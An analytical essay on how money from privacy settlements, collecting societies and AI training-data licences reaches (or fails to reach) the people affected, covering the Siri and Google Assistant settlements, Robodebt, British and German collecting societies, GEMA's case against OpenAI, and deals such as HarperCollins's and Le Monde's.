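Users of Apple's Siri and Google Assistant sued over accidental recordings made when nobody had asked the software to listen. They alleged that the companies shared some of these private conversations with outside contractors. Apple settled for $95 million and Google for $68 million, and both denied wrongdoing.

About 2.19 million of the 85.2 million eligible people claimed money from Apple, according to *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (Levine, 2026), an article on a website that lists class actions. That is 2.6%, even though the administrator sent more than 138 million emails. This claim rate is close to the FTC's average for email and just below the 3% to 5% that KQED's *Apple to Pay $95 Million to Settle Lawsuit Accusing Siri of Eavesdropping* reported from court papers.

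The claim form was probably part of the reason. Claimants had to swear that Siri had switched itself on during a private conversation. People who never noticed a recording could not honestly swear to that, even though the lawsuit was about secret recordings. The form also did little to stop anyone willing to guess.

In *Plaintiffs' Counsel's Motion for Attorneys' Fees and Expenses* (2025), class counsel predicted payments of $20 to $100. People received about $8 per device and at most $40.10, according to CBS News' *Got a bank deposit from "Lopez Voice Assistant"?*. Counsel asked for 30% of the fund. If they received it, about $59.6 million was left after fees and costs, enough to pay about $8 each for 7.4 million devices, or more than three per claimant. If all 85.2 million eligible people had claimed, each would have received about 70 cents.

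The lawyers requested $28.5 million for 22,240 hours, or about $1,280 an hour. That is less than half the hourly figure in the Anthropic and Facebook cases, although the fee percentage is far higher. *Objection of Reilly Stephens* (2025), from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which Frank founded, argued for fees of no more than $19 million. It estimated that this would return more than $10 million to the class, or about $1.35 per device. Eslinger (2025) reported in *Apple Users' Attys Near OK On $28.5M Fees For Privacy Deal* that the judge called the request "legally appropriate" at a hearing.

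In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), no money can go back to Apple. Under the final order, payments that people don't collect within 120 days go towards any unexpected administration costs, and the two sides must propose a charity for the rest.

Google's settlement won final approval on 13 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*), 1.49 million people claimed, and the lawyers will receive $22.7 million, a third of the fund, plus $1 million in costs. That leaves just under $30 per claim before administrative costs. People who bought a device should get $18 to $56 each, while those who claim only because they were recorded, such as a buyer's relatives, should get $2 to $10. Buyers get more because their legal claims were stronger, and the judge had earlier allowed only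 them to proceed as a class. TechRepublic's *Google's $68 Million Settlement* reports that any leftover money goes to a second round of payments and then, if a further round is impractical, to a nonprofit.

Apple has also agreed to pay $250 million for advertising new AI features in Siri that arrived late. Buyers of eligible iPhones would get $25 per device, or up to $95 if few people claim, according to Fortune (2026). Apple probably knows who owns many of those phones, but buyers will still have to file a claim. MacRumors (2026) reported that the judge will consider final approval on 24 February 2027.

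### When the payer already knows whom it harmed

A claim form is for finding out who is owed money and how much. If the company's records already show this, it could pay people without a form. In the FTC's sample, people cashed 55% of the cheques in settlements that paid everyone automatically, about twenty times the share who ended up with money where they had to claim. In the FTC's own refunds, about 67% of recipients cash their cheques when the agency has a customer list, while 5% to 20% of potential claimants apply when it has to invite claims. Public Citizen (2019) concluded from the FTC's data that settlements should avoid claim forms wherever possible.

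Automatic payment works less well for tiny sums. People cashed only 39% of automatic cheques for less than $10. Part of the gap may also come from the companies rather than the method, since only companies with good records can pay automatically. A fairer test would compare both methods using the same payer and the same victims, and Australia's Robodebt scheme comes close to that.

Robodebt and a similar scheme in Michigan used automated rules, not machine learning. They are relevant to AI because in each case a computer system made the same error about thousands of people, and the government that ran it had records of whom it had charged.

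The Australian government took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with the income they had reported while on benefits. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including the fortnights without work, and so to owe money. The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of that.

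In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund the robodebt money it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* describes this as a payout of more than A$1.8 billion, but more than half of that was debt the government stopped demanding. Cancelling a debt reaches everyone who owes it, because the debtor doesn't have to do anything. Refunds were also fairly simple for an agency that already paid benefits to the same people. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) approved a class settlement that added about A$112 million, which group members received in 2022.

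In June 2026, the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for the harm the scheme caused. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered for it. That is 29% of those who received an unlawful debt, although some of the others may not qualify. The government knew how much it had taken from each person, but not who had lost sleep, a home or a job because of the scheme.

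Finding that out is expensive. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, Gordon Legal, the firm that brought the case, will assess each claim, and the government will pay up to A$60 million for administration. That is as much as A$480 per registered person. Omni Bridgeway, which financed the litigation, also expects a return. The Federal Court of Australia (2025) published a proposal under which A$403.55 million of the A$475 million would go to the victims, or about A$3,200 per registered person.

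Michigan followed the same sequence on a smaller scale. From 2013 to 2015, its unemployment agency used software to determine that people had committed fraud, often because they had not answered an online questionnaire. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed about 22,000 of these decisions and found that 93% were wrong. It refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that had taken seven years.

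Private companies can also pay people automatically. In a non-AI monopoly case over Google's app store, state attorneys general negotiated a settlement worth about $630 million to consumers and $70 million to the states, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. Google's records identify the buyers. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Secures $700 Million Google Settlement* describes automatic payments through PayPal or Venmo, followed by a claims process for anyone they miss. Facebook also knew its users, but the Illinois settlement asked them to file claims, and more than three-quarters of them received nothing.

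The case against SafeRent, an American company that scores prospective tenants for landlords, shows a limit of this approach. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, renters with housing vouchers, which cover part of the rent, alleged that the score ignored the vouchers and put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. In 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. Its files could show whom it had scored, but a low score harmed an applicant only if the landlord then turned them away. Many AI harms are like this, because the developer sells the system and someone else uses it to decide. SafeRent also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless outside experts validated the score, which protects future applicants without requiring them to file claims.

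## What collecting societies keep and how they split the rest

A collecting society rarely needs a claim form, because it keeps a list of members and pays them every year. Governments and publishers keep proposing societies as the way to pay people for AI training. Societies also publish accounts, which class-action administrators seldom do, and the British accounts are detailed enough to trace one licence fee through two layers of societies.

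### From a licence fee to a writer's bank account

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells British schools, universities, businesses and public bodies permission to copy from books, journals and magazines. Its authority to license this work comes from the four societies that control it. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) represents writers, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) represents publishers, and two smaller societies, DACS and PICSEL, represent visual artists and picture owners.

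CLA's *Annual Transparency Report 2024* (2025) records £108.9 million in fees for the year to March 2025. Schools, colleges and universities owed about £47.5 million of that, or about £3.74 for each of the 12.7 million students the licences cover, which is too little to justify writing to individual authors for permission.

CLA deducted 11% from renewed licences and 40% from new ones, an average of 12.5% overall. It took nothing for cultural or social purposes. It then paid £47.8 million to the publishers' society PLS, £30.9 million to the authors' society ALCS, £7.3 million to foreign societies, £6.4 million to the two artists' societies and £2.5 million to a newspaper licensing body.

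The second layer of societies also takes a cut. ALCS charged writers 10% but returned £1.9 million of surplus, which brought the effective rate down to 6%, according to its *Annual Transparency Report (Financial Year 2024/25)* (2025). PLS takes a little over 5%, according to Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies*. The table applies these rates to a £1,000 fee and leaves out the foreign and newspaper payments.

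| Where £1,000 goes | Amount |
|---|---|
| CLA's costs | £125 |
| Commission taken by ALCS | £19 |
| Commission taken by PLS | £25 |
| Writers | £299 |
| Publishers | £467 |
| Artists' societies, before their own costs | £66 |

The two layers together cost about 17% of the fee, more than the 10% that Peukert's model allows for running a statutory licence. Owners receive 83% of the fee if publishers count as owners in their own right, and about 36% if only writers and artists count. The total includes journals and magazines, where the publisher often owns the whole copyright, so the publishers' larger portion doesn't show that a writer gets less than half of what a book earns.

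The 6% that ALCS charges also makes it look a little more efficient than it is. Its costs were 12.7% of what it collected, and it covers part of them by investing writers' money before paying it out. Writers still bear that part, because they lose the interest they would have earned if they had been paid sooner.

Individual payments are small. ALCS's *Review of the Year 2024–2025* (2025) describes a record distribution in March 2025 of more than £35 million to over 111,000 writers, an average of roughly £315. The society has to disclose what its directors receive as members, and nine of the eleven writers on its board that year, including Joanne Harris, the author of *Chocolat*, got between £100 and £1,000. All eleven earned more in directors' fees than in royalties. The fees are modest, but because of them a society's governors and its ordinary members don't have quite the same interests.

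Music societies keep similar shares. PPL (2026), which licenses recorded music in Britain for performers and record companies, collected £315.3 million in 2025 and had £273.0 million left to distribute. Its costs were 13.1% of income, and it paid more than 182,000 performers and rights owners, according to its annual review. Australia's Copyright Agency (2026) took 14.9% of one A$7 million pool of fees for administration and 1.5% for a cultural fund.

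Cultural funds can be much bigger than that. French law reserves a quarter of the levies on private copying for cultural projects. In 2013 the EU Court of Justice let Austria send half of its levy on blank recording media to social and cultural institutions, provided those institutions actually benefited the people owed the money. Individual musicians have little say over whether they receive this money directly.

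### Money waiting for an owner

Before a society can pay anyone, it has to work out whose work its customers used. ALCS collected £45.2 million in 2024/25 and had paid out £32.4 million of it by the end of the year, leaving £12.8 million, or about three and a half months' income. CLA was holding back £17.9 million of the fees it had invoiced, or two months' worth, including almost half of what had come from abroad. PRS for Music, which represents songwriters and music publishers, held £268.6 million that it had not yet attributed to anyone, according to its *2025 Annual Transparency Report* (2026). That is under three months' income, based on the £1.24 billion in collections reported in Music Business Worldwide's *The UK's PRS for Music paid out $1.41B to songwriters* (2026). PRS takes four months on average to distribute the money it collects.

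These balances look like ordinary processing delays, though a few sums do get stuck. In 2024/25 CLA discovered £102,881 that it had received in 2017 and never passed on, and it paid the money to its members in May 2025. ALCS had given up trying to match about £113,000 to writers, a quarter of one per cent of a year's collections. It explains that finding the writer often costs more than a small payment is worth, so it lists the titles on its website for writers to check.

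Matching can fail even when the records are excellent. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) runs a compulsory licence that Congress created in 2018 for songs on American streaming services. The services report what their listeners played and pay the MLC's running costs, so the MLC deducts nothing from songwriters. The MLC's *February 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026) reports that it could match only about 84% of one month's royalties to songs in its database. It collected roughly $78.1 million and distributed $58.6 million. The statute lets the MLC eventually divide unmatched royalties among the owners it has identified, in proportion to their market share, so the largest music publishers receive the most.

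British collecting societies follow rules from a 2014 EU directive (2014/26/EU), which Britain wrote into its own regulations in 2016 and kept after leaving the EU. A society must act in its members' best interests and keep their money separate from its own. Its management fees may not exceed its justified and documented costs. It must distribute money within nine months of the end of the year it was collected, unless it has an objective reason for the delay, such as missing usage reports. If it still can't find the owner after three years and a proper search, it may treat the money as undistributable, and its members vote on what to do with it. It can require no more than six months' notice from members who want to leave.

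The directive also requires the annual reports from which these figures come. Outside accountants carry out an agreed list of checks on the reports but don't vouch for them as a whole. No one publishes an equivalent for class members, showing what all the class settlements in a country collected, deducted and failed to deliver each year.

### Germany's publishers lose their share

Publishers get part of the money in most of these schemes, usually on the grounds that they invest in the work. European courts examined that argument, and German publishers lost their automatic share for a few years.

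The dispute began when Reprobel, the society that collected Belgium's copying levy, told Hewlett-Packard that it owed €49.20 for each multifunction printer it sold, and Hewlett-Packard went to court. Belgian law gave half of the levy to authors and half to publishers. In November 2015 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a state could not give part of the authors' compensation to publishers who had no duty to let authors benefit from it, even indirectly. The levy compensates holders of the right to copy for what they lose when others copy their work, and EU law did not include publishers among the original holders of that right.

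Martin Vogel, a German scholarly author, had been making much the same argument against VG Wort, the German society for writers and publishers. For decades VG Wort had paid publishers a flat share, usually half for scholarly work and 30% for fiction. In April 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed with Vogel, ruling that VG Wort had to pay the money to those who owned the claims and that a publisher owned a claim only if the author had transferred it.

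VG Wort then asked publishers to return the tens of millions of euros it had paid them for 2012 to 2015. Authors could choose to let their publishers keep the money. Small publishers warned that the repayments could bankrupt them. C. H. Beck, a large legal publisher, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to take up the case, but the court declined. Later in 2016, a Berlin court applied the same reasoning to GEMA, the German society for songwriters and music publishers.

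Legislators restored the publishers' share in two steps. From December 2016, German authors could agree to share their payments with publishers once a work was published or registered. In 2019 a new EU copyright directive allowed member states to give publishers a share again, and Germany did so in a law of June 2021. Under that law, the author gets at least two-thirds unless the collecting society sets a different division.

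| Out of €100 in levies, before VG Wort's costs | Scholarly author | Novelist |
|---|---|---|
| Until the 2016 ruling | €50 | €70 |
| After the ruling, if the author kept the whole claim | €100 | €100 |
| Since June 2021, at the legal minimum | €67 | €67 |

The ruling did not change the levy on each device, so almost all it did was shift money between authors and publishers. Scholarly authors gained. Although an author won the case, a novelist on the legal minimum gets slightly less than VG Wort used to pay her.

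This natural experiment is good evidence about how such splits come about. Publishers' automatic share followed the law, falling from as much as half to nothing in 2016 and rising to about a third in 2021, even though neither the amount of copying nor the harm it did to publishers changed suddenly in those years. The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether publishers need the money to publish, because levies were a small part of most publishers' income and authors could hand their portion back.

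VG Wort's governance also deserves some blame. Authors and publishers ran the society together, which ought to protect both sides, but for decades it split the money in a way that the courts found had no legal basis. One member had to sue to change it. When the appeals court in the Clearview case sent the settlement back, it was likewise concerned that people with conflicting interests had relied on the same representatives.

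The European rulings apply only to compensation that the law awards. When owners sell a licence voluntarily, a publisher can contribute its own rights and ask to be paid for them.

### A British licence for AI training

CLA and its members have been preparing such a licence for AI. PLS and ALCS agreed to its development in April 2025, mainly for owners who can't negotiate with AI companies themselves, according to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025). The licence would cover training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. CLA announced that it planned to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025, but that autumn's transparency report described CLA as still working to launch it.

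The first stage opened in March 2026, when PLS invited publishers to opt in, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*. Publishers who join can still make their own deals with AI companies. An online store would supply the texts along with permission to use them, according to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*. Authors have to approach ALCS, so coverage will depend on who hears about the scheme and signs up. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) points out that small creators, whom AI threatens most, are the least likely to have the time or knowledge to sign up.

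CLA's web page for the licence lists no developer that has bought it. A CLA representative told a UK parliamentary committee that the market was "in its early stages", and CLA has announced nothing since to suggest that it has a customer for training.

Nor has CLA announced how authors and publishers would divide the fee, but its existing licences are a rough guide. ALCS received about 39% of the money that CLA paid to ALCS and PLS in 2024/25. If a developer paid £10 million and CLA applied its 40% deduction for new licences, £6 million would be left. At the same split, about £2.2 million of that would reach writers after ALCS took its 6%, or £17 each if it were spread equally across all 128,374 ALCS members. If CLA deducted 11%, its rate for renewals, each member would get about £26.

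A 40% deduction would be hard to justify on a single large sale. It probably reflects the work of signing up thousands of small businesses. The rule about documented costs should prevent CLA from keeping £4 million for negotiating one contract. But that rule has never been applied to a sale of this kind, and writers considering the scheme have good reason to ask for the rate in advance.

CLA has had more success with a smaller product. Since May 2025, its business licences have allowed employees to put extracts from participating publishers' works into AI tools as prompts, but not to train the tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*. In the first quarter after the change, more than 1,200 customers renewed on the new terms, and CLA attributed £223,147 of their fees to the AI permissions, or less than £190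 a customer. In 2026, CLA agreed to exchange these permissions with its Australian counterpart (CLA, 2026). The fees come from companies that use AI, not from AI developers.

The Australian version also shows that writers can receive a small share of the money from an AI licence. The business licence of the Copyright Agency (2026) covers AI prompts for participating news organisations, which receive 52% of the money. The agency sets aside 7% for writers and 1% for artists. Some writers may get more through their publishers, depending on their contracts.

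### Songs that a chatbot recited

In Germany, GEMA proposed a licence under which AI companies would pay 30% of their net income from generative AI. It then sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos", in response to simple requests. In November 2025 a Munich regional court ruled for GEMA. It found that the models had memorised the lyrics, that this was itself copying, and that the exception in EU law for text and data mining did not cover it. The court held OpenAI liable for damages but did not set an amount. The ruling was open to appeal.

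If OpenAI has to pay damages, the money will go to GEMA, because songwriters entrust their rights to the society. GEMA would then deduct its costs and divide the rest under its distribution plan, which gives a song's publisher about a third of the income from performances and 40% of that from copies. Under the Berlin ruling of 2016, GEMA needs a legal basis or the songwriter's agreement to pay the publisher's share.

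GEMA's case against OpenAI avoids the problem of matching payments to writers, which affects every training licence. GEMA knew which nine songs the chatbot had reproduced, so it knows who wrote them. Damages for past copying would therefore go only to the writers of those songs. GEMA's many other members, whose lyrics may be in the training data without ever having appeared in an answer, benefit only if the ruling leads OpenAI to buy a licence for the whole catalogue.

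### India's single licence

In December 2025, a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed letting developers train AI on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, with no right for owners to refuse. Developers would have to pay a percentage of the global revenue from their AI products, but only once they began selling them. A government-appointed body would set the rate.

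Under the proposal, a single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect all the royalties. Its members would be copyright societies and other owners' organisations, one for each type of work, and these would pay individual creators. People outside these organisations could register their works to claim a share. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and wanted a right to mine data without payment unless an owner objects.

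In theory, this solves the two problems that have held back the British licence, because developers have to buy and the catalogue is complete. But it relies heavily on one collective, which would have no rival, so owners could not leave it for a cheaper one. Music's experience with the MLC also suggests that much of the money would have no identified owner. Most owners of Indian-language writing online do not belong to any society.

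A licence that broad may also breach international copyright treaties, which allow exceptions only in "certain special cases" that do not conflict with an owner's normal sales or cause unreasonable harm. According to the Kluwer analysis of similar ideas in Europe, a compulsory licence narrow enough to pass this test would leave developers unprotected when a model reproduces its training data, while one broad enough to protect them would probably fail. But private copying levies cover vast numbers of works and have survived the same test, so a broad licence would not necessarily fail.

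### The registry that Google would have paid

The United States nearly got a collecting society for books through a class action. Authors and publishers had sued Google for scanning millions of library books, and in 2008 the parties proposed a settlement that would have let Google sell access to the scans unless the copyright owner opted out. According to slides by Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, Google would have kept 37% of the revenue and a new Book Rights Registry would have received 63% for the owners. Owners would also have received $60 a book.

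The settlement also set default splits between authors and publishers. If a book was out of print and its rights had not returned to the author, the author would have received 65% of the owners' money for a book published before 1987 and 50% for a later one. The author of such a book published in 1995 would have received $31.50 of every $100 in revenue, before the registry's costs.

In the first version, the registry could eventually spend unclaimed money on its own costs and pass the rest to owners who had registered, so the people who ran the registry gained whenever it failed to find an owner. After the US Justice Department objected, a revised version gave the money to an independent trustee, who would hold it for years while the registry searched for the owners, then direct it to charity.

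Judge Denny Chin rejected the revised settlement in March 2011. He thought it went too far in letting Google sell whole books without their owners' permission, and that it would reward Google for copying first by giving it control over unclaimed books. He suggested that making the settlement opt-in would answer many of the objections. Samuelson objected that academic authors, who often care more about readers than royalties, had interests the negotiators did not share. The Copyright Office later proposed a collective licence for the same purpose, but most respondents opposed it.

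### Whether a society could license AI training

Samuelson's 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examines whether collective licensing of AI training data is feasible. According to *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the paper, Samuelson concludes that large publishers may be able to negotiate licences, but individual authors face transaction costs that make collective licensing infeasible without some intervention. She discusses two interventions, a statutory right to payment and a levy on AI products that developers sell.

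*Generative AI*, the slides for a talk by Samuelson (2025), lists obstacles to licensing works for AI training. A developer would need permission from nearly everyone who has posted anything online, and ownership records are poor. It is unclear whether authors or publishers hold the right to license training, since most contracts predate it. America has few collecting societies outside music, and they lack the rights and data developers want. Owners who set prices together may need an exemption from competition law. A compulsory fee might benefit the largest AI companies, which can afford it, by keeping out smaller rivals. Like Sag, Samuelson thinks it is unclear how much any one work contributes to a model, and she says transaction costs "would likely swamp payouts".

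Gervais and Finlay reach the opposite conclusion from the same costs. They argue that a developer training on millions of books could buy one blanket licence but could never make millions of separate deals. Direct licensing would continue for valuable catalogues. They also think a society sells legal certainty, since courts in different countries will keep disagreeing about what developers may copy.

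The American Copyright Clearance Center, the collecting society that published their paper, sells AI permissions itself, and their evidence reflects that interest. They cite three licences as proof that societies are already licensing AI. Stephens, who defends collective licensing, notes in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI* that the American licence covers only a company's internal use of AI, not the training of models. The Australian one covers prompts. They describe the British training licence as recently launched, but the page they cite is only an announcement that CLA is developing it.

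They acknowledge that societies will need clearer mandates from their members for AI uses, better databases, and some way of tracking how models use individual works. Samuelson raises similar objections, so the disagreement is mainly over whether societies can overcome these problems, and at what cost per person.

ALCS's accounts allow a rough answer. The society spent about £5.6 million on administration in 2024/25, or about £50 for each of the 111,000 writers in its March distribution. Paying writers who already belong would cost little extra, because the society has their bank details and a list of their works. Gervais and Finlay are probably right about these writers, and even a fee of £17 a head would be worth passing on. But £50 is more than twice the $22 a year that each person would get if 100 million people shared Peukert's royalties. Samuelson is probably right about the general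 public, whose posts and reviews make up much of the web.

The harder obstacle for a voluntary licence is that developers may not need it. In June 2025, two federal judges in California, including Judge Alsup in the Anthropic case, issued fair-use rulings on AI training, and both rejected the argument that authors are entitled to the licensing income. In the EU, developers may mine text for commercial purposes unless the owner has opted out. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, an extended collective licence, which by law also covers owners who have not joined, could therefore apply only to works whose owners had already opted out of mining. Those owners could then opt out of the licence as well.

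Under a levy or a statutory right to payment, the kinds of intervention Samuelson discusses, developers would have to pay whether or not they wanted to buy licences. The money would have the same legal footing as the copying levies in the Reprobel case. Legislators would have to set the publishers' share, and in Germany the rule on that share changed three times between April 2016 and June 2021.

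## Who is paid when publishers, labels and platforms license data for AI

AI developers have bought few collective licences but have signed many private ones with companies that control large collections. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, a post from an American advocacy group, counts more than 100 deals with publishers and platforms. It puts the money promised to news publishers alone at $3 billion, twice the Anthropic settlement. No judge reviews how the money from a private licence is divided, and no rule requires published accounts like those of the European collecting societies. Unless a contract or a law says otherwise, the seller decides how much goes to the people who wrote, photographed or sang the material.

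### Seven deals out of twenty-four

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, collected information on deals made between 2020 and 2025 from public announcements, company filings and press reports. An appendix lists 24 of them, with the price where it is known and whether creators receive anything. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas conclude that only 7 of these "major deals" pay the original creators and the other 17 pay only intermediaries.

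Their table does not support the second half of that claim. Only nine of the 17 entries have a plain "No" in the column. Three are marked unclear, two not applicable, one partial and one variable. The last is the Anthropic settlement, which pays authors.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas don't define "major". The 24 deals include the $8 billion purchase of a software company, an investment in the data-labelling company Scale AI, free datasets collected from the web and a satellite operator that sells its own pictures. Without those four and the Anthropic settlement, 19 deals remain. Seven pay creators, eight don't, and four are unclear or partial, so the share that pays rises from 29% to 37%.

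They don't define "creator" either, and its meaning shifts. News Corp's journalists earn a salary for their articles but count as unpaid. Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training material, pays them by the hour, and they count as paid. Both groups get a wage from a company that sells what they make. The difference is that Mercor hired its specialists to make data for AI, while News Corp later sold its journalists' articles to a second buyer.

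A separate count gives a lower figure. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, found 73 public deals, of which six mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data. They compare $677.3 million in total disclosed payments with $2,500 in disclosed payments to creators, and describe creators' royalties as "rounding to zero". But $2,500 is what an author receives for one book under the HarperCollins deal. If a thousand authors accepted that offer, they received $2.5 million. The comparison is good evidence that sellers disclose very little about what they pass on to creators, which makes it a poor measure of how much they pass on.

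Secrecy affects all of these counts. The amount is undisclosed in 57 of Jia and colleagues' 73 deals. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs a non-profit that certifies AI models trained on licensed work, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that many more deals never reached the press (*AI and copyright*, 2025). A company that pays its creators has a reason to advertise it, so creators are probably paid less often in the hidden deals than in the public ones.

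Kazlauskas also has a commercial interest in the answer. She is chief executive of Open Data Labs, which created Vana, a network through which people pool their own data for AI developers, according to CoinDesk's *Anna Kazlauskas*. A finding that existing deals leave people out helps to promote Vana. Jia and colleagues use their finding to argue for a marketplace they designed. Some of the data was also carelessly compiled. The online list that accompanies the first paper, Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, puts the deal between Microsoft and the academic publisher Taylor & Francis at $450 million a year, which is Mercor's annual revenue. The paper gives a figure of about $10 million.

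So the counts are a rough guide to how often creators are paid. The individual contracts are more useful, because they show why.

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | What creators get | Who controlled the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins, reportedly to Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years | $2,500 | The author, under a typical trade contract |
| Le Monde to OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta | Undisclosed | 25%, to staff journalists | The newspaper, but French law gives journalists a share |
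| News Corp to OpenAI | Over $250m over five years, partly in credits | Nothing, as far as is known | The employer |
| Wiley to several AI companies | $23m | Nothing, as far as is known | Often the publisher, by assignment |
| Taylor & Francis to Microsoft | About $10m | Unclear | Often the publisher, by assignment |
| Reddit to Google | About $60m a year | Nothing | Users, who give Reddit a broad licence |
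| Shutterstock to several AI companies | $25m–$50m a deal | An undisclosed part, through a fund | Contributors, who give Shutterstock a licence |
| Universal and Warner to AI music companies | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Mostly the label, for recordings |

### One parent company, two kinds of contract

News Corp owns both the *Wall Street Journal* and HarperCollins. In May 2024 it licensed its journalism to OpenAI, and no share for the journalists is known. That November, HarperCollins offered its authors half of the money from an AI licence. The journalists and authors had different contracts, which is a more likely explanation than a difference in generosity, because both deals came from the same parent company within six months.

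Under US copyright law, an employer counts as the author of whatever its staff write as part of their jobs. A staff reporter never owned her articles, so News Corp didn't need to buy the rights from her or ask her permission. A freelancer's rights depend on the contract she signed. OpenAI also paid partly in credits for its own services, which a newsroom can use but can't easily divide among reporters.

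A book author usually starts out owning all rights to the book and licenses some of them to a publisher. Authors Guild's *AI Licensing for Authors* says that trade contracts grant the right to publish a book in certain formats and typically reserve all other rights to the author. The Guild says it knows of no trade contract that listed AI training among the rights granted. Some publishers have argued that a clause about "other electronic rights" covers AI training, but the Guild rejects this argument.

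HarperCollins asked thousands of nonfiction authors to sign a separate addendum licensing their books for AI use. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported that the licence lasts three years, that the author's $2,500 does not count against royalties, and that the addendum creates no wider right to license AI uses. According to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, the buyer may not let its system reproduce more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book, and has promised not to scrape pirate sites.

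The Guild approved of asking authors for permission but objected to their share of the money. It thinks authors should get 75% to 85% of most AI licences, which would be $3,750 to $4,250 of the $5,000 paid per book here, with the publisher earning an agent's fee plus the cost of any extra work. A literary agent usually takes 15%, or $750 in this case. HarperCollins has to justify the additional $1,750 it receives per book by what it contributed, which was the negotiation, the clean text file and the limits on output. That may be a lot for a file it already had, but an author who thought so could refuse. The Guild isn't neutral about publishers' fees, because it represents authors and has a partnership with Created by Humans, a platform that licenses books for AI.

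### A quarter of the money at Le Monde

French newspapers also own their reporters' work for most purposes, but some reporters get a share of the AI licensing revenue. *Le Monde* pays its staff journalists 25% of its revenue from licences with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta as a yearly bonus, according to *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* (Brooker, 2026).

Louis Dreyfus, the chief executive, described this as the company's decision. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit the union's bargaining power. French law also deserves some credit. France gives press publishers a "neighbouring right", related to copyright, that lets them charge online services for reusing their articles, and the same law entitles journalists to an "appropriate and equitable" part of the proceeds. According to a decision published by the Ministère de la Culture, a company agreement sets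 that part, and if the two sides can't agree, either can go to a commission that looks for a compromise. French AI licences commonly rely on this right, according to Briefly's *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists*. So, unlike American unions, this union had a legal claim to part of the money before bargaining began.

*Le Monde* does not publish the total. Open Data Labs' error-prone list puts the OpenAI deal at $1 million to $5 million, with no indication of whether that is a yearly figure. If it is, a quarter of the money, split equally among the newsroom's 570 staff, would be about $440 to $2,200 each per year.

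The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) reached a weaker agreement under the same law. After its deal with Google, it agreed to pay every journalist in its network, including freelancers and those on short contracts, at least €275 a year, according to the union SNJ-CGT (2022). Other French publishers copied the agreement and improved on it. With a flat sum, the agency keeps any increase in what platforms pay until the sum is renegotiated. When AFP licensed its news to the French developer Mistral AI, SNJ-CGT (2025) therefore asked for a new negotiation with every new platform deal. SNJ-CGT (2026) wants a percentage instead.

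The union has also asked for the money to pass through Scam, a French authors' society that already handles its members' royalties, so that management can't cite the payments in wage talks as a reason to hold back something else. Scam would presumably deduct a fee, but the journalists who favour the arrangement think the independence is worth it.

### Rights signed away and rights clicked away

Academic authors, like the textbook authors in the Anthropic settlement, have often signed over the whole copyright. The publisher can then license the text without asking the author, who is owed a share only if the contract promises royalties on such income. Book contracts may promise them, but journal articles normally earn their authors no royalties, so researchers who publish in Wiley's journals would normally get no share of its AI licensing income.

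Some academic publishers still ask authors before licensing their work. The Authors Guild praises Cambridge University Press and McFarland for seeking permission, and Open Data Labs records that Bloomsbury invited authors to opt in to future licences for a 20% royalty. The Guild says other academic presses have offered 25%. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book, those rates would give an author $1,000 or $1,250. That is about half what a trade author would get, because the academic publisher could have licensed the book without asking.

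Reddit's users, by contrast, keep the copyright in their posts. But everyone who opens an account accepts terms that let Reddit use the posts and license them to others without paying them, and few people read those terms. Jia and colleagues are right that Reddit had passed on none of its data-licensing money to users by early 2024, but wrong that it had "banked" $203 million by then. That figure, from Reddit's stock-market filing, is the total value of contracts running for two to three years.

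About 73 million people used Reddit on an average day when it signed with Google. Split equally among them, a year's $60 million would have come to roughly 82 cents each, less than it cost to process one claim in the Facebook face-recognition case. The few users who write most of the useful answers could have received a worthwhile sum, but Reddit would have needed a way to identify them, and no term in the contract gave it a reason to build one.

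Companies can also change their terms after people have posted. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned that doing so quietly may be deceptive, but Jia and colleagues report that Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta have been revising their terms.

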